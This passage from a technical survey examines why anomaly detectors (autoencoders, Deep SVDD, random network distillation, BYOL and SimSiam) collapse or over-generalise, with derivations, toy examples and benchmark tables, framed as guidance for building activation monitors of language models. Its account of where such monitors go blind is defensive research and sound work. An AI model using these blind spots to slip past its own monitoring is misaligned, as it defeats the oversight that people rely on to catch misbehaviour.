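| FastFlow | MVTec AD | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.910 ± 0.009 |
| U-Flow | MVTec AD | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.945 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | MVTec AD | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.908 ± 0.011 |
| FastFlow | VisA | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |
| U-Flow | VisA | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.856 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | VisA | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |

Stability improved most consistently, with less variation between runs in all six comparisons. Mean AUROC rose substantially only for CFlow, which had been the least stable detector. AUROC fell in some categories. For example, CFlow's dropped from 0.977 to 0.721 on images of metal grids, and FastFlow's from 0.918 to 0.710 on cables.

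These experiments compare one type of flow with another, and ordinary flows are also invertible. The results are therefore evidence that a constant determinant makes flow training more reliable on image features, but the claim that it prevents constant collapse in Deep SVDD rests on the derivation. The benchmark version also fixes the scale factors in its linear layers, so the determinant cannot change during training and the log-determinant term does not affect the results.

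## Fixed targets that the detector learns to reproduce everywhere

When the target varies with the input, a constant output no longer gives the lowest loss, so the developer can keep biases and use any activation function. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists this freedom among the advantages of its detector over Deep SVDD. But such a detector can still learn to reproduce the target on anomalies too, a failure called convergence collapse.

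### Where the targets come from

An autoencoder's target is the input itself. Li and colleagues use the input's negative. Their method, contraction matching, borrows from flow matching, a technique for generating data in which a network learns the velocity that carries each point from one distribution to another. They carry every benign input z to the origin, so the velocity is −z. The network f also receives a time t between 0 and 1, and the score is

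s(z) = ‖f(z, t) + z‖

with t fixed at test time. Training minimises the average of the same quantity over benign inputs and random times.

In other detectors, a frozen network supplies the target. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) trained "student" networks on images without defects to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network pretrained on natural images. They expected the students to differ from the teacher on anomalies, because the students had never seen any. Activation-matched finetuning applies the same idea to language models, with the suspect model as the teacher. The teacher can also be untrained, with random weights, as in random network distillation.

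### Copying and projecting fit the benign data equally well

In the three-coordinate example, the copying network and the network that always outputs 0 for the third coordinate both have zero loss on benign data. A linear autoencoder that reproduces the first two coordinates exactly and multiplies the third by a weight w can match either network, depending on w. On an anomaly (a, b, 3), it outputs (a, b, 3w), so its error is 3|1 − w|. The error is 3 when w = 0, which gives the projection to (a, b, 0), and 0 when w = 1, which gives the identity map.

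Benign data don't constrain w, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, which depends on the architecture. With the usual small random weights, w starts near 0 and the detector works. If a residual connection adds the input to the output, w starts near 1 and the detector misses the anomaly. A developer who builds an autoencoder from transformer blocks could make this mistake without noticing, because the training loss looks the same in both cases.

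Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove a more general version for linear networks. Let the frozen target be W\*y and the detector's output Wy, with starting weights W₀. For a benign input y, the gradient of the squared error is

2(W − W\*) y yᵀ

This matrix is zero when applied to any direction orthogonal to all the benign inputs, so training never changes W along such a direction. After training has removed all error on benign data, the error on any input is

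(W₀ − W\*) y⊥

where y⊥ is the part of the input that lies outside the space spanned by the benign data. If W₀ and W\* are independent random matrices with enough rows, the length of this error is roughly proportional to the length of y⊥. With the scaling that Yu and colleagues use, the anomaly in the example has an expected squared error of 18, however long training continues. They prove a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained.

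The protection comes from the mismatch between the starting weights and the target. An autoencoder with a residual connection has almost no mismatch, because its starting weights and target are both close to the identity matrix. The proof also requires that benign data have no variance in the direction of the anomaly.

### When matching the target everywhere is certain

De Melo Costa and colleagues' proof of convergence collapse depends on the support of the training inputs, which is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has a positive probability of containing a training input.

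**Proposition (convergence collapse).** Let the target T be a function fixed in advance, and the detector's output m be trained within a family of continuous functions that includes T. If the training loss is zero, then m(x) = T(x) at every point x in the support of the training inputs. Every such point scores 0, so the AUROC on the support is ½.

*Proof.* The loss is an average of squared errors, which cannot be negative. If the average is zero, the error is zero except on a set of points with total probability zero. Now take any point x in the support. Every ball around x has positive probability, so it contains a point where the error is zero. Smaller and smaller balls give a sequence of such points approaching x. Because m and T are continuous, the error at x is also zero. All scores on the support are therefore equal, and the AUROC is ½. ∎

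In two of the detectors that De Melo Costa and colleagues test, added noise extends the support to the anomalies. In their version of contraction matching, the training inputs are

z = (1 − t)ε + t x

where x is a benign example, ε is Gaussian noise and t lies between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so the support is the whole space. Their rectified-flow detector, which predicts the velocity along a straight path to a fixed endpoint, also trains on noised inputs. For these two detectors the collapse at zero loss is proved.

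The evidence is only experimental for detectors that train on clean inputs, including autoencoders, Deep SVDD, and contraction matching as Li and colleagues originally defined it. De Melo Costa and colleagues note that a limit on how quickly the error can change away from the data would help extend the proof, but they do not assume one.

In the running example, if t is uniform between 0 and 1, the third coordinate of a noised benign input has a mean square of ⅓. The noise therefore raises the projection's loss from 0 to ⅓ but leaves the identity map's loss at 0, so training now favours the identity map, which is useless as a detector. Training a denoising autoencoder favours the projection instead. The autoencoder also receives noised inputs, but its target is the clean original, whose third coordinate is 0, so passing the third coordinate through increases the loss.

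However, a loss of exactly zero is hard to reach. Only about one noised training input in 9,000 has a third coordinate above 3, so a network could have a very low loss and still make large errors there.

AUROC can rise as the loss approaches zero, and the proposition does not imply otherwise. Suppose the benign third coordinate varies slightly, with variance 0.01, and a linear autoencoder without a bottleneck trains on clean inputs from zero weights. After training time τ, the fraction of the error remaining along a direction with benign variance v is e^(−2vτ). At τ = 100, the anomaly's error has fallen from 3 to about 0.4, and a typical benign error to about 0.01. Both keep shrinking by the same factor, so the anomaly remains easy to rank, and AUROC rises from about 0.994 to almost 1. It would drop to ½ only if both errors reached exactly zero. In a real network, AUROC falls during training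 if the errors on anomalies shrink faster than those on benign inputs, which has to be tested experimentally.

### How much detection declines in practice

De Melo Costa and colleagues trained three detectors for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on Cardiotocography, a table of measurements from fetal heart monitoring. Each detector's AUROC rose to an early peak and then fell while its training loss kept decreasing. By the final epoch, the autoencoder had lost 0.128 of its peak AUROC. Contraction matching had lost 0.051, and the rectified-flow detector only 0.017.

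They also trained six detectors for 100 epochs on six other datasets. The table shows how far AUROC had fallen from its peak by the last epoch, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Vertebral | Annthyroid | Pima | Ionosphere | WDBC | Cardio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Targeted-collapse autoencoder | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
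| Deep SVDD | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Random-distance prediction | 0.106 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Rectified flow | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Flow matching | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

Nine of the 36 declines are at least 0.05, and 20 are below 0.02. The measure exaggerates the problem because each decline is measured from the peak, which is the highest AUROC at any epoch. A decline can never be negative, and random fluctuation alone produces small positive values. The largest decline, 0.218, is on the Vertebral dataset, where the best remedy that De Melo Costa and colleagues propose has an AUROC of only 0.55. The experiments show that long training can harm these detectors, but none shows a fall from good detection to chance.

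*EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports no such decline on two datasets when the training data contained no anomalies. The autoencoder's AUROC instead rose steadily until training converged. Two datasets are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the linear calculation above, in which longer training helps.

*EfficientAD* (2023), however, reports that in a student–teacher detector for defects in images of manufactured objects, more training images can improve the student's imitation of the teacher on anomalies, which makes detection worse. More benign data, the usual remedy for overfitting, can therefore make this problem worse. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes unwanted generalisation to using the same kind of network for student and teacher, and recommends different architectures.

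The closest evidence on language models comes from Yu and colleagues. They generated up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem with Llama-3.2-3B, then selected one using a reward model, a network that scores answers. With many candidates, this method tends to select unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a predictor to reproduce the reward model's activations on typical answers, and subtracted the prediction error from each answer's score.

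Two full-size predictors reproduced the activations best, with a loss of 0.127, but the accuracy of the chosen answers was 80.2% and 78.4%. Four lightweight predictors had losses between 0.242 and 0.281 and accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger predictors were too good at reproducing activations from unfamiliar answers. However, the differences are small, and the lightweight predictor with the lowest loss had the highest accuracy in its group. Accuracy also depends on the reward model, so it measures anomaly detection only indirectly.

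### Random networks as targets

Random network distillation began as a way to reward game-playing agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor to match a frozen random network and used its error to measure novelty. They considered the objection that a powerful optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, as a copy of the target would.

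Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether the predictor learns to reproduce its fixed target even on unfamiliar inputs. They trained it on images of zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so unfamiliar digits did have higher errors. They concluded that standard gradient training does not cause the predictor to match the target everywhere. But they tested only one type of data, and a later result shows that their conclusion does not always hold.

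Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained a predictor on points arranged in a circle. The empty region inside the circle received scores as low as the circle itself. To explain this, they analyse very wide networks, whose errors split into separate patterns across the training data. The expected squared error in pattern i is proportional to

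(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² · qᵢ

where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the target, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An error persists only if the target contains patterns that the predictor finds hard to learn. A random network with the same architecture as the predictor contains mostly patterns that are easy for it.

Jeong and colleagues therefore replace the random network with cosine waves. Each output of the target is √2 cos(ω·x + β), where β is a random phase and the entries of ω are random with standard deviation 1/α. A smaller α gives waves that change over shorter distances and are harder to extrapolate.

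In the running example, suppose the predictor matches this target on benign data and ignores the third coordinate. An input with third coordinate d then has an expected score, averaged over the outputs, of

2(1 − exp(−d²/2α²))

The anomaly at d = 3 scores only 0.09 with α = 10, but 1.98 with α = 1. Reducing α further causes false alarms. At α = 0.05, a harmless deviation of 0.1 scores 1.73, compared with 0.01 at α = 1. Jeong and colleagues give the same warning about random variation unrelated to the task. They suggest setting α to a half, a third or a fifth of the median distance between training examples.

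The evidence for cosine-wave targets comes from toy data and reinforcement learning. On 18 simulated locomotion datasets, replacing the random network with cosine waves raised the average score from 82.5 to 87.8. No comparable test exists for language-model activations, where random networks have done poorly as targets. When Yu and colleagues chose among 512 candidate answers by prediction error alone, accuracy was 72.9% with a random target and 79.8% with the reward model's activations as the target.

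### Bottlenecks

An autoencoder with a bottleneck compresses its input to an embedding with fewer numbers, so it cannot copy every possible input. In the running example, a linear autoencoder with a two-number embedding must use both numbers for a and b, so the anomaly (a, b, 3) has an error of 3.

But the same autoencoder reproduces (100, 100, 0) perfectly, although this point is 141 standard deviations from the benign mean. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has this weakness. Such an autoencoder projects inputs onto the directions in which benign data vary most, so any point in the space spanned by those directions has zero error, however far it is from the data. The Mahalanobis distance would easily detect such a distant point.

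Nonlinear networks can fail in similar ways. Beyond the edge of the data, a ReLU network often behaves like a linear one, because no further units switch on or off. Bouman and Heskes found regions of near-perfect reconstruction outside the training data even when the bottleneck held a single number. Sigmoid units reduced this problem, but reconstruction error stayed low between separate clusters of benign data.

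They also trained an image autoencoder with a two-number embedding on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching the embedding space, they generated an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Such failures varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared in one epoch and returned in the next. A few successful tests therefore do not show that an autoencoder is reliable.

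A bottleneck can also be too narrow. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) studies benign data made up of several groups. Suppose half of the benign activations are (a, 0, 0) and half are (0, b, 0). A linear autoencoder that reproduces both groups must also reproduce every sum of their members, so the anomaly (3, 2, 0) has zero error. With a one-number embedding, the autoencoder cannot reproduce both groups. If it keeps the first coordinate, every benign input in the second group has an error of |b|, which causes false alarms. No bottleneck width lets a linear autoencoder avoid both problems.

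A nonlinear network could solve this problem by keeping the larger coordinate and setting the other to zero, but minimising reconstruction error does not guarantee that it will learn to do so. Yamaç and colleagues perturb copies of benign inputs and add a loss term that rewards reconstructions of the original and penalises outputs that stay too close to the perturbed copy. In the first example, perturbing the third coordinate would raise the identity map's loss and leave the projection's loss at zero.

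The guarantee covers only the perturbations that the developer samples. For an activation monitor, the developer would have to perturb activations in the directions in which misbehaviour will differ from benign data, and those directions are unknown.

### Early stopping and label-free stopping rules

If detection peaks early, the developer could stop training at the peak. De Melo Costa and colleagues show that in very wide networks, stopping early has much the same effect as penalising complexity. The network first fits the patterns that are easiest for it, and training time determines how closely it fits the rest.

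The peak is hard to find. In the Cardiotocography experiment, the best epoch varied by more than a factor of 100 and depended on the random seed. The developer can't identify it from the training loss or the loss on held-out benign data, and has no labelled anomalies with which to measure AUROC. Tuning the number of epochs may account for part of contraction matching's published performance. Li and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.867 on the 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a standard benchmark for anomaly detectors. De Melo Costa and colleagues obtained 0.843 when they reran the method in their own code without this tuning.

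Huang and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They divide each input's loss by the total, which gives fractions uᵢ that sum to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ uᵢ ln uᵢ

Entropy is high when the losses are similar and low when a few inputs account for most of the total. Four losses of 1 give an entropy of 1.39, and losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 give 0.84. If the training data contain a few anomalies, low entropy suggests that the detector has fitted the normal inputs but not the anomalies, so the rule stops training when entropy is near its minimum. On ADBench, an autoencoder with this rule outperformed ensembles of autoencoders and took less than 2% of their training time.

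The rule works only if the training data contains anomalies. In a purely benign set, the inputs with the highest losses are unusual benign ones, and the entropy doesn't show how the detector treats anomalies. The rule could help a developer who has unlabelled inputs from deployment, if some of them are anomalous, but not one who has only trusted data.

### A kernel smoother that cannot copy distant anomalies

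De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that fixed-target detectors fail because nothing ties their output on an unfamiliar input to the nearest training examples. Their first remedy replaces the network with a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the benign examples xₙ. For a new input q,

x̂(q) = Σ wₙ(q) xₙ  
score s(q) = ‖q − x̂(q)‖

The weight wₙ(q) is proportional to exp(−‖q − xₙ‖²/2h²), and the weights sum to 1. Nearby examples count most, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. To choose h, the method predicts each benign example from the others and minimises the average error after discarding the largest 10% of errors. De Melo Costa and colleagues call the method kernel contraction matching. It uses no gradient training, so there is no stopping time to choose.

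A weighted average of the benign examples lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The score is therefore at least the distance from q to the hull. In the running example, the hull lies in the plane where the third coordinate is 0, so the anomaly's score is at least 3 for every choice of h.

The guarantee does not apply inside the hull. If the benign examples are evenly spaced around a circle, an anomaly at the centre is equally far from all of them, so their weighted average is the centre itself and the anomaly scores exactly 0. An even simpler score, the distance to the nearest benign example, would equal the radius of the circle. De Melo Costa and colleagues say they did not separately evaluate anomalies inside the hull.

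On the 47 ADBench datasets, the smoother had the highest mean AUROC of 46 methods, at 0.871. The next two, a diffusion-based method and a graph neural network, scored 0.865 and 0.860, which De Melo Costa and colleagues treat as a tie. An ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.83. The smoother took a median of 0.33 seconds to fit on one processor core.

### Tying a network to the smoother

Some developers need a trainable network, for example because they want to fine-tune it later. For them, De Melo Costa and colleagues propose the kernel-anchored regulariser, which allows the network to make only a limited correction to the smoother. For contraction matching, the output is

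m(x) = −x̂(x) + ρ · u(x) / (1 + ‖u(x)‖)

where u is an ordinary network. The correction is always shorter than ρ, so the score differs from the smoother's by less than ρ at every input. With ρ = 0.5, the anomaly in the running example scores more than 2.5 however long training continues. Any benign input that scores 2 or less under the smoother is certain to rank below it.

De Melo Costa and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 on all 47 datasets, after rescaling each feature to unit variance. AUROC fell by less than 0.02 from its peak to the final epoch on 42 of them. With ρ = 100, which leaves the network almost unconstrained, the decline exceeded 0.02 on only 14 datasets. The difference grew with longer training. On four datasets trained for 500 epochs, the decline was at most 0.0022 with ρ = 0.5 and between 0.018 and 0.069 with ρ = 100.

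The regulariser prevents the decline but does not improve on the smoother overall. It raised AUROC by 0.019 on Annthyroid and 0.028 on Pima, but its mean AUROC over all 47 datasets was within 0.001 of the smoother's. The regulariser keeps the network close to a poor detector where the smoother performs near chance, as on Vertebral. De Melo Costa and colleagues recommend using the smoother alone when the only purpose is scoring inputs.

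All 47 datasets are tabular, and none contains language-model activations. The smoother's mean AUROC was about 0.88 on datasets with at most 10 features and 0.85 on those with more than 50. An activation vector can have thousands. The convex hull of 200 such vectors has at most 199 dimensions, so a new benign activation will almost always lie outside it. The minimum score then applies to benign inputs as well as anomalies, and detection depends on whether anomalies lie further from the hull than new benign activations do.

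## Stop-gradients and predictor asymmetry

A two-branch detector trains its target as well as its encoder, so both branches can learn to output the same constant. Since 2020, image researchers have trained two-branch systems that do not collapse in practice, although the constant solution is still possible. These systems rely on a stop-gradient, a predictor and sometimes a slowly changing target network.

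### Two views of an activation

These systems train on pairs of views, which are two versions of the same input. For photographs, the views are usually two random distortions, such as different crops with altered colours. An encoder embeds both views, and the predictor is trained to predict one embedding from the other. Only information that both views share helps with this task, so training tends to discard the rest.

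Activations have no standard distortions, but a developer could form pairs in several ways.

| Pair of views | What the views share | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens in one layer | Topic and context | Much of each activation depends on the particular word |
| One token in two layers | Whatever the layers in between preserve | Residual connections copy much of the earlier layer, so prediction may be too easy |
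| Two paraphrases of a prompt | Meaning | The language model must process every input twice |
| Visible and masked parts of a response | Context | Several different contents may fit the masked part |

In *Representation Without Reward*, Sengupta (2026) built pairs from the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B. One kind of pair contained the average activations of each half of a response. Another used the visible part of a response to predict a masked block a quarter of the response long.

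### BYOL and the averaged target

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, first used a frozen, untrained random network as the target. They fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the classifier was right 1.4% of the time. They then trained a second network to predict the random network's embeddings, and a linear classifier fitted to the second network's embeddings was right 18.8% of the time. The second network could then be used as a better target.

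Their system, BYOL, repeats this improvement continuously. Gradient descent trains an online network, which includes a predictor. A target network has the same design but no predictor, and it has its own weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Distort a picture in two random ways to make two views.
2. Pass one view through the online network to get a prediction, and the other through the target network to get a target.
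3. Scale both vectors to length 1 and compute the squared distance between them. Then swap the views and add the second distance to the first.
4. Update the online weights θ by gradient descent, treating the target as constant.
5. Move the target weights ξ slightly towards the online weights: ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

Grill and colleagues start with τ = 0.996, so each step moves the target weights 0.4% of the way toward the online network's weights, and the target lags the online network by roughly 250 steps. They raise τ to 1 by the end of training. With a standard image network, a linear classifier on BYOL's embeddings reached 74.3% accuracy.

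They acknowledge that the loss permits a constant output, but give two reasons why training might not reach it. One is that step 5 does not update the target weights to reduce the loss. If gradient descent chose those weights, it could make the target constant, because a constant is the easiest thing to predict. Step 5 instead copies the online network, including any new information in its embeddings.

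The other reason assumes an optimal predictor, one that outputs the average target for each online embedding. The remaining error is then the part of the target's variance that the online embedding does not explain. Discarding information from the embedding can't reduce this error, and a constant embedding has the highest error because it explains none of the variance. As long as the target still varies, gradient descent should therefore move the online network away from a constant output. Grill and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since a real predictor is never exactly optimal.

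In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) still use both the averaged target and the stop-gradient when training a model to predict the embeddings of hidden image regions from visible ones. They note that averaged targets prevent trivial solutions but don't explicitly control how the embeddings are distributed. Their predictor also estimates its uncertainty, which correlates with its errors. A monitor that predicts masked activations might also need uncertainty estimates, because ambiguous context can cause a high error even when the model is behaving normally.

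### SimSiam and the parts that matter

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the averaged target to see whether it was necessary. In their system, SimSiam, both views pass through the same encoder f, and a predictor h acts on one side at a time:

loss = ½ D(h(f(x₁)), stopgrad(f(x₂))) + ½ D(h(f(x₂)), stopgrad(f(x₁)))

D is the negative cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and has a minimum of −1. Chen and He changed one part at a time and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

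| Change to SimSiam | Accuracy | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | Embeddings stay spread out |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Loss quickly reaches −1 and outputs become constant |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Outputs collapse |
| Predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% | Loss stays high, without collapse |
| No batch normalisation in the final layers or predictor | 34.6% | No collapse, but training is less effective |

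The network without a stop-gradient had the same predictor and normalisation as the successful one, so those parts do not prevent collapse by themselves. A stop-gradient alone does not prevent it either. Without a predictor, each half of the loss pulls one embedding towards the other, and the gradients of the two halves add up to half the gradient of the same loss with no stop-gradient.

SimSiam's success also shows that an averaged target is not essential. Grill and colleagues first reported 0.3% accuracy without one, but later reached 66.9% by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

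Researchers explain these results in different ways. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between improving the encoder with the targets fixed and updating the targets. Sabby and colleagues derive a similar alternation, in which the predictor stands in for a term that the loss omits from a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one embedding reveals about the other. They call this an idealised justification, not a guarantee that training converges. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the effect to "de-centering", in which the predictor contributes a part of the gradient that pushes embeddings away from their common mean.

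### A one-dimensional case

The effect of each device is easiest to see when the encoder and predictor are single numbers. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two views be x₁ = x + e₁ and x₂ = x + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The loss is

L = ½ · average of (p w x₁ − stopgrad(w x₂))²

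The average of x₁² is 1.25 and the average of x₁x₂ is 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

dw/dt = p w (1 − 1.25p)  
dp/dt = w² (1 − 1.25p)

Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by p gives both the same right-hand side, so w² and p² change at the same rate and w² − p² stays constant throughout training. Unless w reaches 0, p tends to 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is the best multiplier for predicting one view from the other.

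Suppose training starts at w = 1 and p = 0.5. Then w² − p² stays at 0.75 throughout. When p reaches 0.8, w² is 0.75 + 0.64 = 1.39, so the encoder weight w settles near 1.18.

Without the stop-gradient, the encoder can also reduce the loss by shrinking the target. The equation for p stays the same, but w now follows

dw/dt = −w (1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

The expression in brackets is at least 0.45 for every p, so w shrinks to 0 at least as fast as e^(−0.45t). From the same start, w is below 0.012 by t = 10.

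The stop-gradient does not prevent collapse from every starting point. If training starts at w = 0.3 and p = 1.5, w² − p² stays at −2.16, so p can never fall below √2.16 ≈ 1.47. Because w shrinks whenever p is above 0.8, the encoder collapses even with both the stop-gradient and the predictor in place.

Setting w = 0 still gives a loss of zero for any p, while the loss in the successful run starts at 0.28 and ends at 0.31. A stop-gradient and a predictor therefore change the path of training but not the set of minima. A developer who trained several monitors this way and kept the one with the lowest loss would choose a collapsed monitor if any had collapsed.

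Removing the predictor fixes p at 1. Then w shrinks at a rate of 0.5w without the stop-gradient and 0.25w with it. The stop-gradient halves the speed but doesn't change the direction, as Chen and He's argument implies.

When training starts from w = 0.3 and p = 1.5, an averaged target with weight u delays the collapse but does not prevent it. The encoder adjusts quickly until p·w = 0.8u, and because p is at least 1.47, w is then at most 0.54u. The target's weight therefore keeps shrinking towards the encoder's, and the encoder's weight shrinks in response. With τ = 0.996, u halves about every 380 steps.

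### What the score can detect in this example

A monitor could use the squared prediction error, (p w x₁ − w x₂)², as its anomaly score. For the successful encoder, with p = 0.8 and Gaussian variables, this score has an AUROC of 0.72 if an anomaly makes the two views unrelated without changing the distribution of either. The embedding's squared distance from the benign mean has an AUROC of 0.5 for the same anomaly, because the embedding's distribution is also unchanged.

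The comparison reverses if an anomaly adds 3 to both views. The predictor's input and target then shift similarly, so the prediction error grows little and its AUROC is only 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the distance from the mean. When the views are neighbouring tokens, prediction error alone is therefore unreliable for detecting a change that affects both tokens in the same way.

Every score in this example is proportional to w², so shrinking the encoder does not change the ranking until rounding erases the differences between outputs. This can happen early if a network with biases collapses to a nonzero constant. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, consecutive numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so differences much smaller than that are lost when outputs are close to 1.

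### Predictor speed and weight decay in linear networks

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, study linear networks in which w and p are matrices. They prove that removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor makes the encoder's weights tend to zero under mild conditions. For networks with both, they assume that the input has equal variance in every direction and that the predictor matrix is symmetric. The predictor then tends to line up with the directions along which the embeddings vary independently, and each direction follows the one-dimensional equations separately.

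Some directions can therefore collapse while others survive, which is called dimensional collapse. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on photographs, the embeddings' variance grew in some directions and shrank towards zero in others.

Their theory also explains why a faster predictor helps. If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder, the constant quantity becomes w² − p²/α. Starting from w = 0.3 and p = 1.5, the encoder doesn't collapse if α is above about 18, because p can then reach 0.8 before w reaches 0. But if the predictor is very fast, the encoder learns little. Starting from w = 1 and p = 0.5 with α = 100, w grows only to 1.002.

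Tian and colleagues found a similar limit on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When they repeatedly replaced a linear predictor with an estimate of the optimal one, accuracy was at most about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% when they trained the predictor with gradient descent. This counts against the idea that the predictor should always be optimal.

If weight decay adds −ηw and −ηp to the two equations, the difference between w² and p² shrinks over time, so the final encoder no longer depends on its starting weights in the same way. However, very small weights now collapse to zero. With w equal to p, this happens from any starting value below about 0.12 when η = 0.1, and from every starting value when η is above 0.2.

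| Set-up in the one-dimensional case | Starting w, p | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 1, 0.5 | 1.18 |
| The same, without the stop-gradient | 1, 0.5 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 0.3, 1.5 | 0 |
| The same, with a predictor 20 times faster | 0.3, 1.5 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a predictor 100 times faster | 0.3, 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor, η = 0.01 | 1, 0.5 | 0.79 |
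| Stop-gradient and predictor, η = 0.25 | 1, 0.5 | 0 |

In the STL-10 experiments, a small amount of weight decay was useful, raising BYOL's accuracy from 70.6% to 74.5%.

Tian and colleagues trained SimSiam on ImageNet with a linear predictor and got 68.1% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 0.1% when they forced the predictor's matrix to be symmetric. On STL-10, the symmetric version worked when the target was a moving average of the encoder. Their theory suggests this helps because the target lags behind and stays smaller while the encoder's weights are growing quickly, which gives the predictor an easier goal and time to align with the embeddings.

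### Directions that learn at different speeds

The equations above use squared distance, whereas BYOL and SimSiam effectively use cosine similarity. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, compare the two. They compute the predictor directly from the embeddings, so that it multiplies each independent direction by a number λ that rises with the embeddings' variance there. With squared distance, the embedding's component ẑ along such a direction follows

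dẑ/dt ∝ λ(1 − λ)ẑ

It grows when λ is below 1 and shrinks when λ is above 1, so every direction tends to λ = 1. The loss has no term for variance, but training regulates it anyway. Halvagal and colleagues derive what happens when either device is missing:

| Devices | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and predictor | Every λ tends to 1 | The λ values become equal |
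| No stop-gradient | Every λ shrinks to 0 | The λ values grow without limit |
| No predictor | No learning | The λ values become equal, but very slowly |

Simulations of small linear networks matched these predictions. The "no learning" entry differs from the one-dimensional result, in which an encoder without a predictor shrinks at a rate equal to the noise variance. Halvagal and colleagues average over the noise before calculating the change, which removes the shrinkage term. The noise variance in their simulations was only 0.01, so any such shrinkage would have been slow.

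The factor λ also slows learning in directions with little variance. The relative growth rate is about 0.01 at λ = 0.01, compared with 0.25 at λ = 0.5. This is a disadvantage for an activation monitor because Min and colleagues found the most informative anomalies in dimensions where clean activations vary little.

Halvagal and colleagues propose a modified loss, IsoLoss, that removes the factor. On CIFAR-10, IsoLoss reached 91.5% accuracy with or without an averaged target. With the same type of predictor, the unmodified loss reached 92.0% with an averaged target and 12.1% without one, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proofs assume a linear network and independent normal inputs, but image networks behaved in a broadly similar way.

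### Collapse that appears late in training

A training run can look healthy for a long time before it collapses. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this in a model without a network. Each example and each class label has its own embedding, and training pulls every example towards its label. If every example belongs to exactly one class, the labels stay apart. But if training pulls a fraction r of the examples towards all the labels at once, these "frustrated" examples slowly draw the labels together until they coincide.

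Fitting the ordinary examples takes time of order 1 and collapse takes time of order 1/r, so collapse is about 20 times slower when r = 0.05. Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained image networks this way. Accuracy rose quickly and later fell, while the loss kept decreasing.

They then add a linear map W as the predictor. Without a stop-gradient, labels can differ at a fixed point only if a certain matrix has an eigenvalue of 1/(1 − r). This value exceeds 1 whenever r is above 0, but no eigenvalue of that matrix can exceed 1, so all the labels must coincide. With a stop-gradient, labels can differ along directions in which W² multiplies vectors by 1 − r, provided the labels average to zero in those directions.

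Yao and colleagues also emphasise that the stop-gradient does not change the loss landscape. In a single run on handwritten digits, it kept the labels apart for 200 epochs, but they warn that rare collapses can still occur, especially in long training. A developer should therefore keep measuring the spread of the embeddings until training ends. For a monitor, frustrated examples would be benign inputs whose two views do not match consistently, such as a response that changes topic halfway through.

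### Choosing where to stop the gradient

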